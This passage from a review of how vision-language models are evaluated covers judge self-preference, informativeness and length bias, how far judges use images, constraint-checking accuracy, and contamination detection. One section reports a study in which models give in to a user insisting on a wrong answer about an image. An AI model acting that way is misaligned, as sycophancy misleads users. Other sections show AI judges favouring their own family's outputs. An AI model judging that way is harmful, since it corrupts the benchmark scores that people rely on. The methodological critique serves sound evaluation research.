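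Two other studies from 2026 found much less bias. In *VoxMem*, Sethu, Holden and colleagues (2026) tested how well 15 audio models remember spoken conversations. Their judge, Gemini-3.7-Flash, did not take the test, but three other Gemini models did, so it might have favoured models from its own family. To check, they had GPT-5.6-Luna mark 11,978 of the answers again. The two judges agreed on 98.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.95.

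The Gemini judge was slightly stricter overall. It scored the Gemini models 0.13 points lower than the GPT judge did and the other models 1.00 points lower, a difference that Sethu and colleagues report as a favour of 0.88 points towards the Gemini models. Some of this difference may be due to more accurate marking by the Gemini judge. On questions that the conversation could not answer, a refusal was correct only if it cited missing evidence, but the GPT judge accepted 32 refusals that did not, such as "I do not have access to previous conversations". If all 32 came from models outside the Gemini family, they would account for about 0.33 of the 0.88 points. Even a favour this small could affect the ranking, because the top three models on the shortest conversations were within 0.9 points of each other and two of them were Gemini models.

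*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) studied sycophancy in VLMs by having a user insist on a wrong answer after the model had correctly answered a question about an image. In each case, GPT-5.4-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash judged whether the VLM had given in. These three models were also tested, and Mistral Small 4 served as a comparison from outside their families.

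All three judges marked the same responses, so a logistic regression could separate the effect of a judge and a model sharing a family from each judge's strictness and each model's sycophancy. The odds of a judge finding sycophancy in the reasoning were 1.02 times as high for models from its own family as for other models. For the final answer, the ratio was 1.04. A ratio below 1 would have indicated leniency, so there was no sign of favouritism on average.

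The average combines judges that behaved differently. After adjustment for overall strictness, the GPT judge found 4.3 points less sycophancy than expected in its own model's reasoning, and the Claude judge found 7.7 points more in its own. But the adjustment depends on the Gemini judge, which was erratic. It found sycophancy in 70.1% of GPT-5.4-Mini's responses, while the other two judges averaged 42.5%. If the Gemini judge is excluded, the GPT judge found 4.4 points less sycophancy than the Claude judge in GPT-5.4-Mini's responses and 3.0 points less in Gemini's, so it was only 1.4 points more lenient towards its own model than towards Gemini.

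The most likely reason for the low bias in these studies is that both gave the judge the correct answer. The audio judge received a reference such as "paused" and had to decide whether the response meant the same thing. The sycophancy judges received the true answer and the wrong one that the user had pushed. In Philautia-Eval, by contrast, the judge had to rate from 0 to 100 how well a sentence covered the "important" content of an image, which leaves much more room for preference.

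The text-only results partly support this explanation. MMLU questions have a single right answer, but Roytburg and colleagues did not give it to their judges, and some judges strongly favoured their own wrong answers. Human reference captions did not remove the bias in Philautia-Eval, perhaps because a judge can't tell from a reference caption whether a different but accurate caption deserves 80 or 90. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by giving the same judges the same responses with and without an answer key.

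The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because a self-score of 3.02 and a favour of 0.88 points are in different units, and a judge whose scores barely vary could produce both. The two studies also used newer judges than Philautia-Eval did, but the text-only evidence gives little reason to expect stronger models to be fairer. An answer key helps only if someone independent wrote it, because a key written by a tested model can replace the judge's preference with generator self-bias.

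### Possible causes

Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges favour their own model's text partly because its wording is familiar. A model tends to write text to which it assigns a high probability, and it still assigns that text a high probability when judging it. Earlier text-only studies had found that judges overrate such text.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wording by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style. An "attractive" style cut Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference from 18.7 to 7.2 points and the 70B version's from 3.3 to 1.4. A humorous style cut Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. This suggests that wording explains only part of the bias. The drop for Llama-3.1-8B may be partly an artefact, however. If rewriting brings the two answers closer in quality, the gold share moves towards 50%, and the measured self-preference of a judge that often guesses will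 shrink even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

In the same study, Chen and colleagues tested shared training data by training the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on one set of 200,000 conversations. Self-preference fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points for Llama and from 2.1 to 1.1 for Qwen. The developers' own trained versions, which had learned from different data, scored 6.1 for Llama and 7.6 for Qwen. Shared data may not have made the judges fairer, because each model may have learned to rate the other's answers as highly as its own. Both might then favour each other over a third model, which would be family bias, but the experiment did not include a third model. A related effect, preference leakage, can occur when a tested model has trained on the judge's output.

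Nobody has tested shared components in the same way. Koyama and colleagues point out that LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector, the part that passes image information to the language model. But LLaVA-NeXT also shares some of LLaVA-1.5's training data, its image encoder and its series of language models, so any of the four could explain the high score LLaVA-1.5 gave it. LLaVA-1.5 favoured LLaVA-OneVision almost as much, although that model has a different image encoder and a different language model. This points towards training data, since LLaVA-OneVision's training data includes descriptions written by a LLaVA-NeXT model.

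With images, a model may also favour its own caption because it misreads the picture in the same way twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro described some wood as beehives and added a beekeeper who was not there. Most of the other judges gave this caption a below-average score, but Gemini gave it full marks. DeepSeek-VL2 mistook a bow for a blowgun and gave its own caption 94 out of 100. Both models may have favoured their own style, but it is at least as likely that they misread the picture again when judging.

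In text, shared mistakes do not seem to explain the remaining self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues obtained similar results when they compared the judge's wrong answers only with identical wrong answers from other models. The same control would work for captions. Researchers could take a caption that mistakes wood for beehives, find or write another that makes the same mistake in different words, and ask the model that wrote the first caption to score both. If it gives both high marks, the cause is a misreading of the image rather than a preference for its own writing.

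## Experiments on whether judges use the image and check each constraint

A judge with no favourite can still mark badly if it barely uses the picture or overlooks a broken constraint. An early large test of how well VLMs judge was the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* benchmark, which Chen and colleagues released in 2024. Six VLMs wrote about 17,000 responses to image tasks from 14 datasets. Six of the researchers then marked the responses, and VLM judges marked them in the same three formats:

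| Format | Measure of agreement with people | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro Vision | LLaVA-1.6-34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one response from 1 to 5 | Correlation (higher is better) | 0.490 | 0.304 | 0.184 |
| Pick the better of two, or call a tie | Accuracy | 63.6% | 50.9% | 46.0% |
| The same, leaving out ties | Accuracy | 77.3% | 61.5% | 64.8% |
| Rank several responses | Edit distance (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.432 | 0.501 |

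The edit distance measures how much the judge's ranking must change to match the human one, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4V's judgments were closest to human judgments in every format, and Chen and colleagues concluded that VLMs were reasonably good at comparing two responses but poor at scoring and ranking. Gemini gave most responses about 4 out of 5 and seldom gave a 1 or 2. Its scores also varied between runs. Over six runs, Gemini gave the same score more than half the time for only 5.4% of responses, compared with 61.1% for GPT-4V.

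The benchmark also showed position bias, a preference for an answer because of where it appears, and length bias, a preference for longer answers. When the ranking prompt contained the example "ABCD", LLaVA returned that order 88.2% of the time. When GPT-4 lengthened responses without changing their intent, GPT-4V scored them 0.6 points higher on average and Gemini scored them 0.75 points higher.

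These judges are long out of date, but one side experiment produced an early sign of what later studies found. Without the image, GPT-4V agreed with people on 86.8% of pairs, excluding ties, in a sample of 425 pairs. With the image, it agreed on 80.6% in a larger set. The samples differ, so this does not show that images make judges worse. The image mattered more for scoring, where GPT-4V's correlation with people was 0.557 with the image and 0.299 without it. Still, a judge that can pick the response people prefer without seeing the image must be relying on something in the text.

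### The answer that says more

In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) find that judges can favor an informative answer even when it doesn't match the image. By informativeness they mean how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, context or explanation. In their main example, someone asks for the name of a park in a photograph. One answer correctly says that no name is visible. The other gives a name and claims that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge prefers the second answer, although the same model answers that the picture does not show the name when asked the question directly.

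To measure this bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair of answers without the image and decide which was more informative. On 100 pairs from each of two benchmarks, its choices matched people's 91% and 94% of the time (kappa 0.82 and 0.88). They then divided the pairs according to whether people had preferred the more informative answer or the less informative one. Informativeness bias is the judge's accuracy on the first group minus its accuracy on the second. On the pairs from *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, the results were as follows:

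| Judge | Accuracy when the better answer says more | Accuracy when the better answer says less | Informativeness bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

Chance accuracy is 50% in both groups, so all four judges do worse than chance on pairs where the better answer is less informative. This is hard to see in their overall accuracy because such pairs make up only 32% of the set. A rule that always chose the more informative answer, without using the image, would be right on the other 68%. None of the eight judges that Zou and colleagues tested did better than that under an ordinary prompt, and the best, Gemini-2.5-Pro, scored 67.6%.

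Removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by only 1.0 point on this set and 3.2 points on VL-RewardBench, a harder set of pairs. Zou and colleagues conclude that judges make almost no use of images. That is a little too strong, because if the image corrected 10% of verdicts and spoiled 9%, accuracy would also change by one point even though the judge was using the image. The gap between the two groups of pairs is better evidence, because it shows whether the judge follows the text or the image when they support different verdicts.

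Informative answers tend to be long, so length bias could explain the apparent informativeness bias. To test this, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o pad the shorter answer in each pair with repetition and kept only pairs whose lengths then differed by no more than about five words. The informativeness bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini-2.5-Flash, so length explains part of the bias, but most of it remains.

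The human labels also need some scepticism. Zou and colleagues define people as unbiased, but they found many labelling errors in both benchmarks and corrected them before running the experiments. In one case, people had preferred a long answer that placed an American flag to the right of a red car and then advised pushing the car left to bring it closer to the flag, which suggests that detailed explanations can mislead people too.

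### Correcting the answers before comparing them

One remedy is to have the judge answer the question itself and compare both answers with its own. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% when the better answer contained less information, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% when the better answer contained more. Overall accuracy fell by 1.4 points. The judge's own answer was usually short, and it treated true details missing from that answer as unsupported.

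Zou and colleagues' method, BIRCH, avoids this by building the standard of comparison out of the two answers:

1. The judge checks each answer against the image, corrects what is wrong and removes claims that the image does not support, with an explanation. For example, it changes "Boeing 747" to "a commercial airliner" and notes that the exact model is uncertain.
2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
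3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses between them.

The anchor covers every detail in either answer, so a true detail does not count against the answer that contains it. The method needs one extra pass through the model and roughly doubles the time per pair.

Across eight judges and two benchmarks, accuracy rose by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o improved from 66.5% to 75.8% on the *MLLM-as-a-Judge* pairs, and Llama from 65.3% to 75.1%. When the better answer said less, GPT-4o improved from 26.3% to 45.3% and Llama from 29.3% to 50.7%.

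These gains help to settle whether the judges cannot see the errors or can see them but overlook them. Zou and colleagues give examples of a judge contradicting its own answer, which support the second explanation but do not show how often this happens. BIRCH uses the same model and image with no further training, so much of its gain must come from visual ability that the judge had but did not use. Extra computation alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because having the judge write a caption first also takes an extra pass and made little difference.

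Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o remains below chance on the pairs where the better answer is less detailed. A judge can leave an error uncorrected when it writes the anchor, as one did with "5.2 million" where the image showed 5,200 million. It can also write a sound anchor and still choose the more detailed answer.

### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

*MM-JudgeBias* tests judges that score a single response. The judge first scores a response from 1 to 10, given the question and image. The researchers then change the question, the image or both, keep the response the same, and ask for a second score. The score should fall if the change removes or contradicts information needed to judge the response, and stay the same if the change is irrelevant.

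Two measures capture these expectations. Let y be the first score and ŷ the second. For changes that matter, bias-deviation is the fall in the score divided by the largest fall possible:

BD = max(y − ŷ, 0)/(y − 1).

Suppose a judge gives 9 to the response "Two people are crossing the road and a third is on the phone", and then gives it 3 when a black rectangle replaces the photograph. The fall is 6 out of a possible 8, so BD is 0.75. For changes that do not matter, bias-conformity is 1 minus the movement in either direction as a share of the largest movement possible:

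BC = 1 − |y − ŷ|/max(y − 1, 10 − y).

If the judge gives 9 to the original and 8 after a slight change to the photograph's appearance, BC is 1 − 1/8, or about 0.88. Higher is better on both BC and BD, but neither is enough alone. For example, a judge that gave everything a 9 would have a perfect BC and a BD of zero.

The benchmark has 1,804 samples, drawn from 29 earlier benchmarks, and nine kinds of change. The researchers tested 26 models, some of them both with and without extended reasoning. The averages below cover all of them, and the last two columns show two strong models with reasoning:

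| Change | Measure | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | BD | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| Empty question | BD | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Black image and empty question | BD | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated question | BD | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Unrelated image | BD | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Detailed caption added to the question | BC | 0.856 | 0.936 | 0.911 |
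| Irrelevant image added to a text-only task | BC | 0.905 | 0.947 | 0.961 |
| Harmless visual edits | BC | 0.835 | 0.889 | 0.867 |
| Words from the question written on the image | BC | 0.874 | 0.933 | 0.908 |

Nearly every judge detects when a response does not fit the question, which requires only the text, but far fewer detect when it does not fit the image. If GPT-5.1's average score changes applied to a response it first scored 9, substituting an unrelated image would lower the score only to about 6.6, and substituting a black one to about 7.5. A harmless edit to the image would change the score by about 1.1 points, so blacking out the image affects this judge's score only slightly more than a harmless edit does.

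The results for an empty question are harder to interpret, because a judge can often guess the question when the response fits the image, and a high score may then be reasonable. With a black image, the judge has nothing to check the response against and arguably should refuse to score it. The researchers therefore let three judges abstain. Qwen3-VL-8B did so on 26.1% of samples, GPT-5 mini on 17.2% and LLaVA-Critic-7B on 6.5%. On the samples they still scored, all three reacted even less to missing inputs than before. Qwen's average BD for missing inputs fell from 0.377 to 0.176, presumably because it abstained on many of the cases it would otherwise have marked down. Letting a judge abstain is therefore useful, but it does not make the remaining scores trustworthy.

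Prompting the judge to inspect the question, image and response separately before scoring raised Qwen's overall average from 0.660 to 0.726 and GPT-5 mini's from 0.612 to 0.645. Larger models were not always better judges, as the 72B version of LLaVA-Critic had a lower average than the 7B version.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions and selected the best of every three, and it ties with Gemini 3 Pro for the highest overall average (0.869). Generator self-bias is possible here too, although people reviewed the questions and Claude Opus 4.5, from another developer, scored 0.858. The large differences between models are more informative than the order at the top. They show that some judges can use the image reliably, but a benchmark builder cannot assume that a strong model will. VC-IFEval's comparison of responses with and without the image checks whether the tested model used the image, so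 it doesn't show whether the judge did.

### Judges in 25 languages

The evidence so far comes almost entirely from English. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026) introduced MM-JudgeBench, a benchmark of more than 60,000 pairs of answers in 25 languages. Gemini 3 Pro translated the questions and answers from English, and 22 VLMs chose the better answer in each pair. Half of the benchmark extends VL-RewardBench. The other half covers charts and had no human preferences, so GPT-5 supplied the labels. At least two of three human evaluators agreed with GPT-5 on 93.5% of a sample of 300.

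One of their examples looks like informativeness bias. Two answers describe a dog tied to a bench, and one adds an invented inscription on the bench, "WATSON BOWL". Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite rejected this answer in English because of the inscription, but in French it chose the answer and praised the extra detail.

On the VL-RewardBench pairs, GPT-5 averaged 81.3% and varied little by language, from 81.7% in English to 80.6% in Kazakh. Qwen3-VL-32B, the best open model, averaged 68.8% but dropped to 62.0% in Kazakh. Gemma-3-27B scored 50.2% in English and 40.1% in Kazakh. VL-RewardBench kept pairs that several small models got wrong, which favours pairs in which the worse answer is tempting and helps explain scores below 50%.

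Some of the drop outside English may come from the translations. When Laskar and colleagues used a weaker translator, Qwen3-VL-32B's average fell to 64.4%, and with the weakest it fell to 58.1%. The ranking of the Qwen judges stayed the same, so comparisons between judges are safer than claims about how much harder a language is.

To measure position bias, Laskar and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and took the difference in accuracy. On the VL-RewardBench pairs, the difference was 2.5 points for Qwen3-VL-8B, 36.4 for the smaller Qwen3-VL-4B and 55.9 for InternVL-3.5-2B. It was also larger outside English:

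| Model family | Position bias in English (points) | Position bias in other languages (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 11.0 | 14.4 |
| InternVL-3.5 | 15.8 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-3 | 5.1 | 10.0 |

This measure can miss position bias. If the better answer comes first in a share p of the pairs, a judge that always picks the first answer scores p in one order and 1 − p in the other. When p = 0.5, the two scores are equal and the judge appears unbiased. The low figures on the chart pairs, from 0.9 to 6.2 points, may therefore reflect a balanced order rather than unbiased judges. Counting how often the verdict changes when the answers are swapped would avoid this problem.

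Laskar and colleagues measured length bias by counting how often a judge preferred a longer answer that was wrong. The open models' rates were 34–43% on the VL-RewardBench pairs and 50–71% on the charts. It is unclear from their definition whether these are percentages of all the judge's mistakes or of the pairs in which the longer answer was wrong, so the rates mean little on their own. They do show that length bias varies with the material as well as the judge.

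GPT-5's accuracy depended more on the type of task than on the language. It chose correctly on 87.7% of the mathematical pairs and 83.6% of the pairs testing for invented details, but on only 60.9% of the pairs with general instructions. Of the three types, general instructions are the closest to the open-ended image tasks in the instruction-following tests.

### One constraint at a time

Checking constraints separately gives a judge less freedom than choosing the better of two answers. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a text-only study, tested whether judges get these smaller decisions right. It has 141 instructions with 653 constraints. A small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, wrote the responses, and people labelled each constraint "yes", "partial" or "no". For example, one instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e". The response is "Sunlight glows on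 a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The labels are "yes" for the number of sentences, "yes" for grammar and "no" for avoiding "e", which appears in "near", "lone" and "tree".

People labelled 555 of the 653 constraints "yes". A judge that answered "yes" every time would therefore be right 85.0% of the time, and that is better than most of the real judges managed:

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
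|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with reasoning | 85.8% | 0.598 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, without reasoning | 85.5% | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 82.8% | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 80.9% | 0.616 |
| Always "yes" (calculated) | 85.0% | 0.306 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so each label counts equally. A label's F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the judge's uses of the label that are correct, and recall R is the share of the label's true cases that the judge identifies. A judge that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.92 for that label and zero for the other two.

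Only three of the eleven judge settings were more accurate than always answering "yes". Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best macro-F1 but was less accurate than always answering "yes", because it found more of the failures but also raised some false alarms. Most judges marked partly satisfied constraints "yes" more often than "partial". With only 33 partial cases and 65 clear failures, small differences between judges on these labels are unreliable, but nearly all the judges did poorly on them.

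The verdicts were also unstable. When Lee and colleagues asked for each verdict five times with some randomness in the output, GPT-5.2 with reasoning gave inconsistent verdicts on 14.7% of the constraints and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 5.2%. With the randomness turned off, reordering the parts of the judging prompt or reformatting its list of constraints still changed between 2.9% and 10.5% of the verdicts. These changes were about as likely to correct a mistake as to cause one.

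*ComplexIF*, also text-only, shows how this affects a whole benchmark's scores. Besides its code-marked tasks, it has 1,471 tasks with 10,003 requirements, such as keeping to a persona. Code checks about a fifth of these requirements, and a model judges the rest. Xu and colleagues compared three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B). Any two agreed on 94–96% of the requirements, but kappa was only 0.53–0.64 because each judge marked about 90% of the requirements as met.

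If two such judges each mark 80 of 1,000 requirements as failed and agree on 940, for example, they share only 50 failures. Each judge therefore passes more than a third of the requirements that the other marks as failed. Kappa is 0.59, in the middle of the range that Xu and colleagues found.

Changing the judge barely affected the rankings because the judges differed consistently in strictness. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most lenient judge for 12 of the 14 tested models and GPT-5.5 was the strictest for 13, so changing the judge moved nearly all the scores in the same direction. The correlation between any two judges' rankings was at least 0.97. Averaging thousands of noisy verdicts can produce a stable ranking of models, but it doesn't reduce the noise in a verdict on a single response.

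Neither study used images, so neither measured how well judges check visual constraints. Judges probably do worse on a visual constraint, such as "count the vehicles on the main street", than on a text constraint, because they must also read the picture accurately.

### When the judge filters draft items

A filter makes this kind of isolated decision each time it accepts or rejects a draft, and no ranking averages out its mistakes. These experiments tested judges on responses, so applying the results to drafts is an inference, but in both cases the judge sees much the same inputs, namely an image, a question or instruction, and a text that may not fit them.

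Most drafts are sound, just as most constraints in *MCJudgeBench* are met, so a filter can look accurate while doing little to remove faulty drafts. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, about the rate among the hard items in *AutoBench-V*, and that the filter accepts 96% of the sound drafts and 60% of the faulty ones. It makes the right decision 87.6% of the time, compared with 85% for accepting everything, but the share of faulty items falls only from 15% to 9.9%. Builders who report only a filter's overall agreement with people leave out the most important number, the share of faulty drafts it catches.

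Informativeness bias can also lead a judge to accept invented detail. GPT-4o chose the worse answer in 73.7% of the pairs where that answer was the more informative. The reference "Two people are crossing the road and a third is on the phone" may lose to one that adds a dog on a lead, even if the photograph contains no dog. A pipeline that writes several references for each image and has a judge keep the best may systematically choose such detail. A tested model that describes the scene accurately would then lose a point for leaving out the dog.

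A builder can measure a filter's weaknesses as *MM-JudgeBias* does, by deliberately damaging items that people have verified and counting how many the filter rejects. Swapping in an unrelated photograph tests whether the filter uses the image at all. Changing "a third" to "a fourth" or adding a dog to the reference is a harder test and closer to the errors that generators make. Faults in real drafts may be even harder to catch, because a generator tends to make mistakes that look plausible to other models. The measured rejection rate is therefore probably an upper limit on the share of real faults the filter catches.

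BIRCH suggests a stricter filter, in which the checking model corrects the draft reference against the image and then compares the two versions. This would probably catch the invented dog, because the model has to look for support for each detail. It would be less likely to catch the omission of a pedestrian half hidden behind a van, because the checking model may not see the pedestrian either. The *MCJudgeBench* results favour asking for a separate verdict on each constraint, repeating the question, and sending drafts with unstable verdicts to a person. But repetition exposes only the judge's uncertainty, so it would not help if the judge confidently accepts the dog every time.

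## Tests for leaked and shared training material

A benchmark with sound items and a reliable judge can still give misleading scores if a tested model was trained on the same or related material. This can happen in four ways. In a whole-item leak, the training data contains the photograph, the task and the reference together. In a text leak, it contains only the task and the reference, often because a developer trained the underlying language model on web text. In an image leak, it contains the photograph with some other text, such as a caption, so the model may already have learned what the picture shows. In the fourth case, no test material leaks, but one model or pipeline produces both the training data and the test, so a model trained on that data learns the kinds of task, constraint and answer in the test. This case falls outside the usual definition of contamination, and searching the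 training data for test items will not reveal it.

Where the training data is public, such a search is the most direct check. *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) compared patient and slide barcodes in the training sets and benchmarks for VLMs that read pathology slides, and found that 92.3% to 100% of cases overlapped. The models were more accurate on leaked slides than on clean ones, although a benchmark can share a patient's slides with a training set without sharing any questions.

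The filter in *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026) generally removes a training example only if both its image and its text closely match a test item, because either match alone can be misleading. For example, thousands of legitimate training examples include the question "What colour is the car?" The rule suits leaks of whole items, but it would keep a test photograph paired with a different question. The paper also acknowledges that the filter can't remove what the language model memorised in its earlier training.

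### Shuffled options and missing words

Developers of leading models rarely publish their training data, so researchers look for signs of memorization in the models' answers. *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (Song, Lai and colleagues, 2024) uses a framework called MM-Detect to make small changes that should not matter to a model that understands the item. For multiple-choice questions, it shuffles the options so the right answer moves to a different letter. For captions, it translates the sentence into Chinese and back, hides the key words in both versions, and asks the model to fill them in with the image in view. A model that can complete the original sentence but not the rephrased one has probably seen the original before.

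The main measure, Δ, is accuracy after the change minus accuracy before it, so a clearly negative Δ suggests a leak. A second measure, Φ, is the share of items that the model gets right before the change and wrong after it. Song and colleagues use Φ to look for leaks of individual items when Δ is near zero.

The researchers tested MM-Detect by retraining LLaVA-1.5-7B with test items planted in its training data. When they planted 1,340 science questions from ScienceQA, accuracy rose from 61.4% to about 70%, and Δ, the change in accuracy when the answer options are shuffled, moved from roughly zero to between −2.1 and −3.4 points. The method detected the leak, but Δ captured only part of its effect. The planted items raised accuracy by an average of 9.0 points with the original options and 5.9 points with the shuffled ones. About two thirds of the gain remained after shuffling, so the model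 had evidently learned more than the letter of the right answer.

Song and colleagues then tested nine open models and three proprietary ones on five benchmarks, two with multiple-choice questions and three with captions. They found signs of leakage in both groups, and more on older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drop on multiple-choice questions, losing 5.3 points on ScienceQA's training questions and 2.4 on its test questions, but nothing on the newer MMStar. On the caption set COCO, the three proprietary models each lost between 2.2 and 3.7 points.

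Many of the smaller drops could be chance. The study classes a drop of 0.2 points on multiple-choice questions, or two items in a thousand, as a minor leak. Claude's 5.3-point drop is nearly five standard errors from zero, but its 2.4-point drop on the test questions and GPT-4o's 3.7-point drop on COCO are both slightly under two standard errors from zero. Even a real drop can have a cause other than a leak. A model that favours option A, as some judges favour the first answer, loses points if the shuffle moves right answers away from A.

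Φ is an even weaker test. Even with no leak, a model that guesses among four options has a 19% chance (¼ × ¾) of being right before the shuffle and wrong after it. Fuyu-8b had the highest Φ on MMStar, 17.7%, and its accuracy of 28.2% was barely better than guessing.

To find where leaks had entered, Song and colleagues also gave MMStar questions, which need the image, to the text-only language models on which several of the VLMs were built. They told the models to output "I don't know" if they did not know the answer. Llama 2 7B, the basis of LLaVA-1.5, answered 25.6% correctly, Qwen-7B 13.2% and Yi-6B 3.4%. Song and colleagues conclude that some of the leakage came from text pre-training, before the models had trained on any images. This is plausible, because MMStar collects its questions from earlier benchmarks. However, a model that ignored the instruction and guessed among four options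 would score about the same as Llama 2 7B. Song and colleagues checked that the instruction suppressed lucky guesses, but a score so close to the chance rate is weak evidence of leakage. They add that VLMs showed more leakage if their language models did, but the rank correlation across six language models is only 0.43.

Comparing a model with one that can't have seen the test helps show whether apparent signs of leakage are real. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) found such signs on SLAKE-En, a medical question set, in models trained on medical data. The researchers then ran BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model that could not plausibly have had the same exposure. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the medical models, so the signs were not evidence of a leak.

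### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

If the right answer itself changes, a memorised answer becomes wrong. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, use this to detect contamination. In their example, a question asks for the speed limit on a road, and the sign in the photograph says 35. They produce a similar picture in which it says 45. A model that reads the sign will change its answer, while one that has memorised the item may still choose 35. The method has five steps:

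1. Pick one of the wrong options at random as the new right answer.
2. Have GPT-4o write a detailed description of a picture in which that answer would be correct, using the original image, the question and both answers.
3. Have the image generator Flux draw the picture. An add-on called ControlNet supplies the outlines of the original, so the layout stays much the same.
4. Discard any altered item that does not have one clear answer.
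5. Test the model on both versions, and flag it as contaminated if it does worse on the altered one.

The altered items are also model-made, and many were faulty, partly because Flux renders text and complex shapes poorly. People kept 440 of the 765 items from RealWorldQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, and about a third of the 1,500 from MMStar. Park and colleagues also tried OpenAI's o3 as the filter. It kept 294 of the RealWorldQA items, 253 of which people had also kept. The two filters made the same decision on only 70% of the items (kappa 0.42), although the researchers describe this overlap as high agreement. Detection still worked on o3's selection, so it doesn't seem to depend on the exact choice of items.

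To have models whose history they knew, Park and colleagues contaminated two open ones on purpose, training them on the test items for one to three passes. Some runs used standard fine-tuning and others used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. These are the MMStar results with LoRA:

| Model | Original items | Altered items | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, clean | 37.8% | 69.3% | +31.5 |
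| LLaVA-1.5-7B, one pass | 52.5% | 44.2% | −8.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three passes | 54.3% | 38.2% | −16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, clean | 62.0% | 78.2% | +16.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, one pass | 78.4% | 71.3% | −7.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, three passes | 96.0% | 63.6% | −32.3 |

On both MMStar and RealWorldQA, every contaminated model did worse on the altered items and every clean model did better. The same was true when the contaminated models had trained on paraphrased questions, though some of the drops were then only a few points.

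Earlier detectors did much worse on the same models. One looks for a rise in blind accuracy, but LLaVA's blind accuracy on MMStar fell from 19.4% to 8.7% after three passes of standard fine-tuning. Another, CircularEval, rotates the options and counts an item only if the model is right every time. It failed to flag LLaVA as contaminated after two and three passes with LoRA. A third replaces the wrong options with right answers to unrelated questions, which should help a clean model more than one that relies on memory. On MMStar it missed all six contaminated versions of LLaVA. Three methods designed for text gave no consistent signal either. One scores how well a model completes a test question, and the clean Qwen2-VL scored 38.4% on RealWorldQA. The versions contaminated with LoRA scored higher, as expected, but those contaminated with standard fine-tuning scored at most 14.6%, so they appeared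 less contaminated than the clean model. Park and colleagues also class MM-Detect's option shuffling as unreliable.

Park and colleagues tested their method under easier conditions than real leaks would provide, because most of their contaminated models had trained only on benchmark items. In the most realistic run, they mixed RealWorldQA into LLaVA's usual 665,000 training examples and trained for one pass. The model scored 51.8% on the original items and 50.0% on the altered ones, which they count as a detection. But the gap is only eight items out of 440 and could be chance. The leak also hadn't inflated the score, since the clean model got 52.1% on the original items.

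The simple rule in the last step can also miss a leak when the altered items are easier. Clean LLaVA scored 31.5 points higher on the altered MMStar items than on the originals. If a leak raised its score on the original items by five points and lowered its score on the altered items by 20, the rule would miss it because the model would still score higher on the altered items. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did better on altered items, but this doesn't prove they were clean. Park and colleagues assumed they were and used them to check for false alarms.

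### Looking for individual items

Membership inference tries to tell whether a model has trained on one particular item. Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova (2026), in *FiMMIA*, built a tool that does this for images, video and audio. It relies on the model's loss, a number that is high when the model finds a text improbable. The tool makes 24 variants of the item's text by replacing, deleting, repeating or swapping words, and leaves the image alone. It then compares the loss on the original with the loss on each variant. If a model has memorised the original wording, small changes should affect the loss in a characteristic way. A small neural network learns this pattern from a model before and after fine-tuning on known items, and the leakage score is its average output:

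A = (1/24) Σ f(L − L′ₖ, e − e′ₖ),

where L is the loss on the original, L′ₖ is the loss on variant k, and e − e′ₖ is the difference between numerical representations of the two texts' meaning.

Emelyanov and colleagues report results as AUC, the chance that a leaked case scores higher than a clean one. An AUC of 50% is no better than guessing. A detector trained on Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 96.2% on that model but only 65.8% on Gemma-3-4B. The average over all pairs of image models was 88.7%. For video, the worst pair scored 53.6%.

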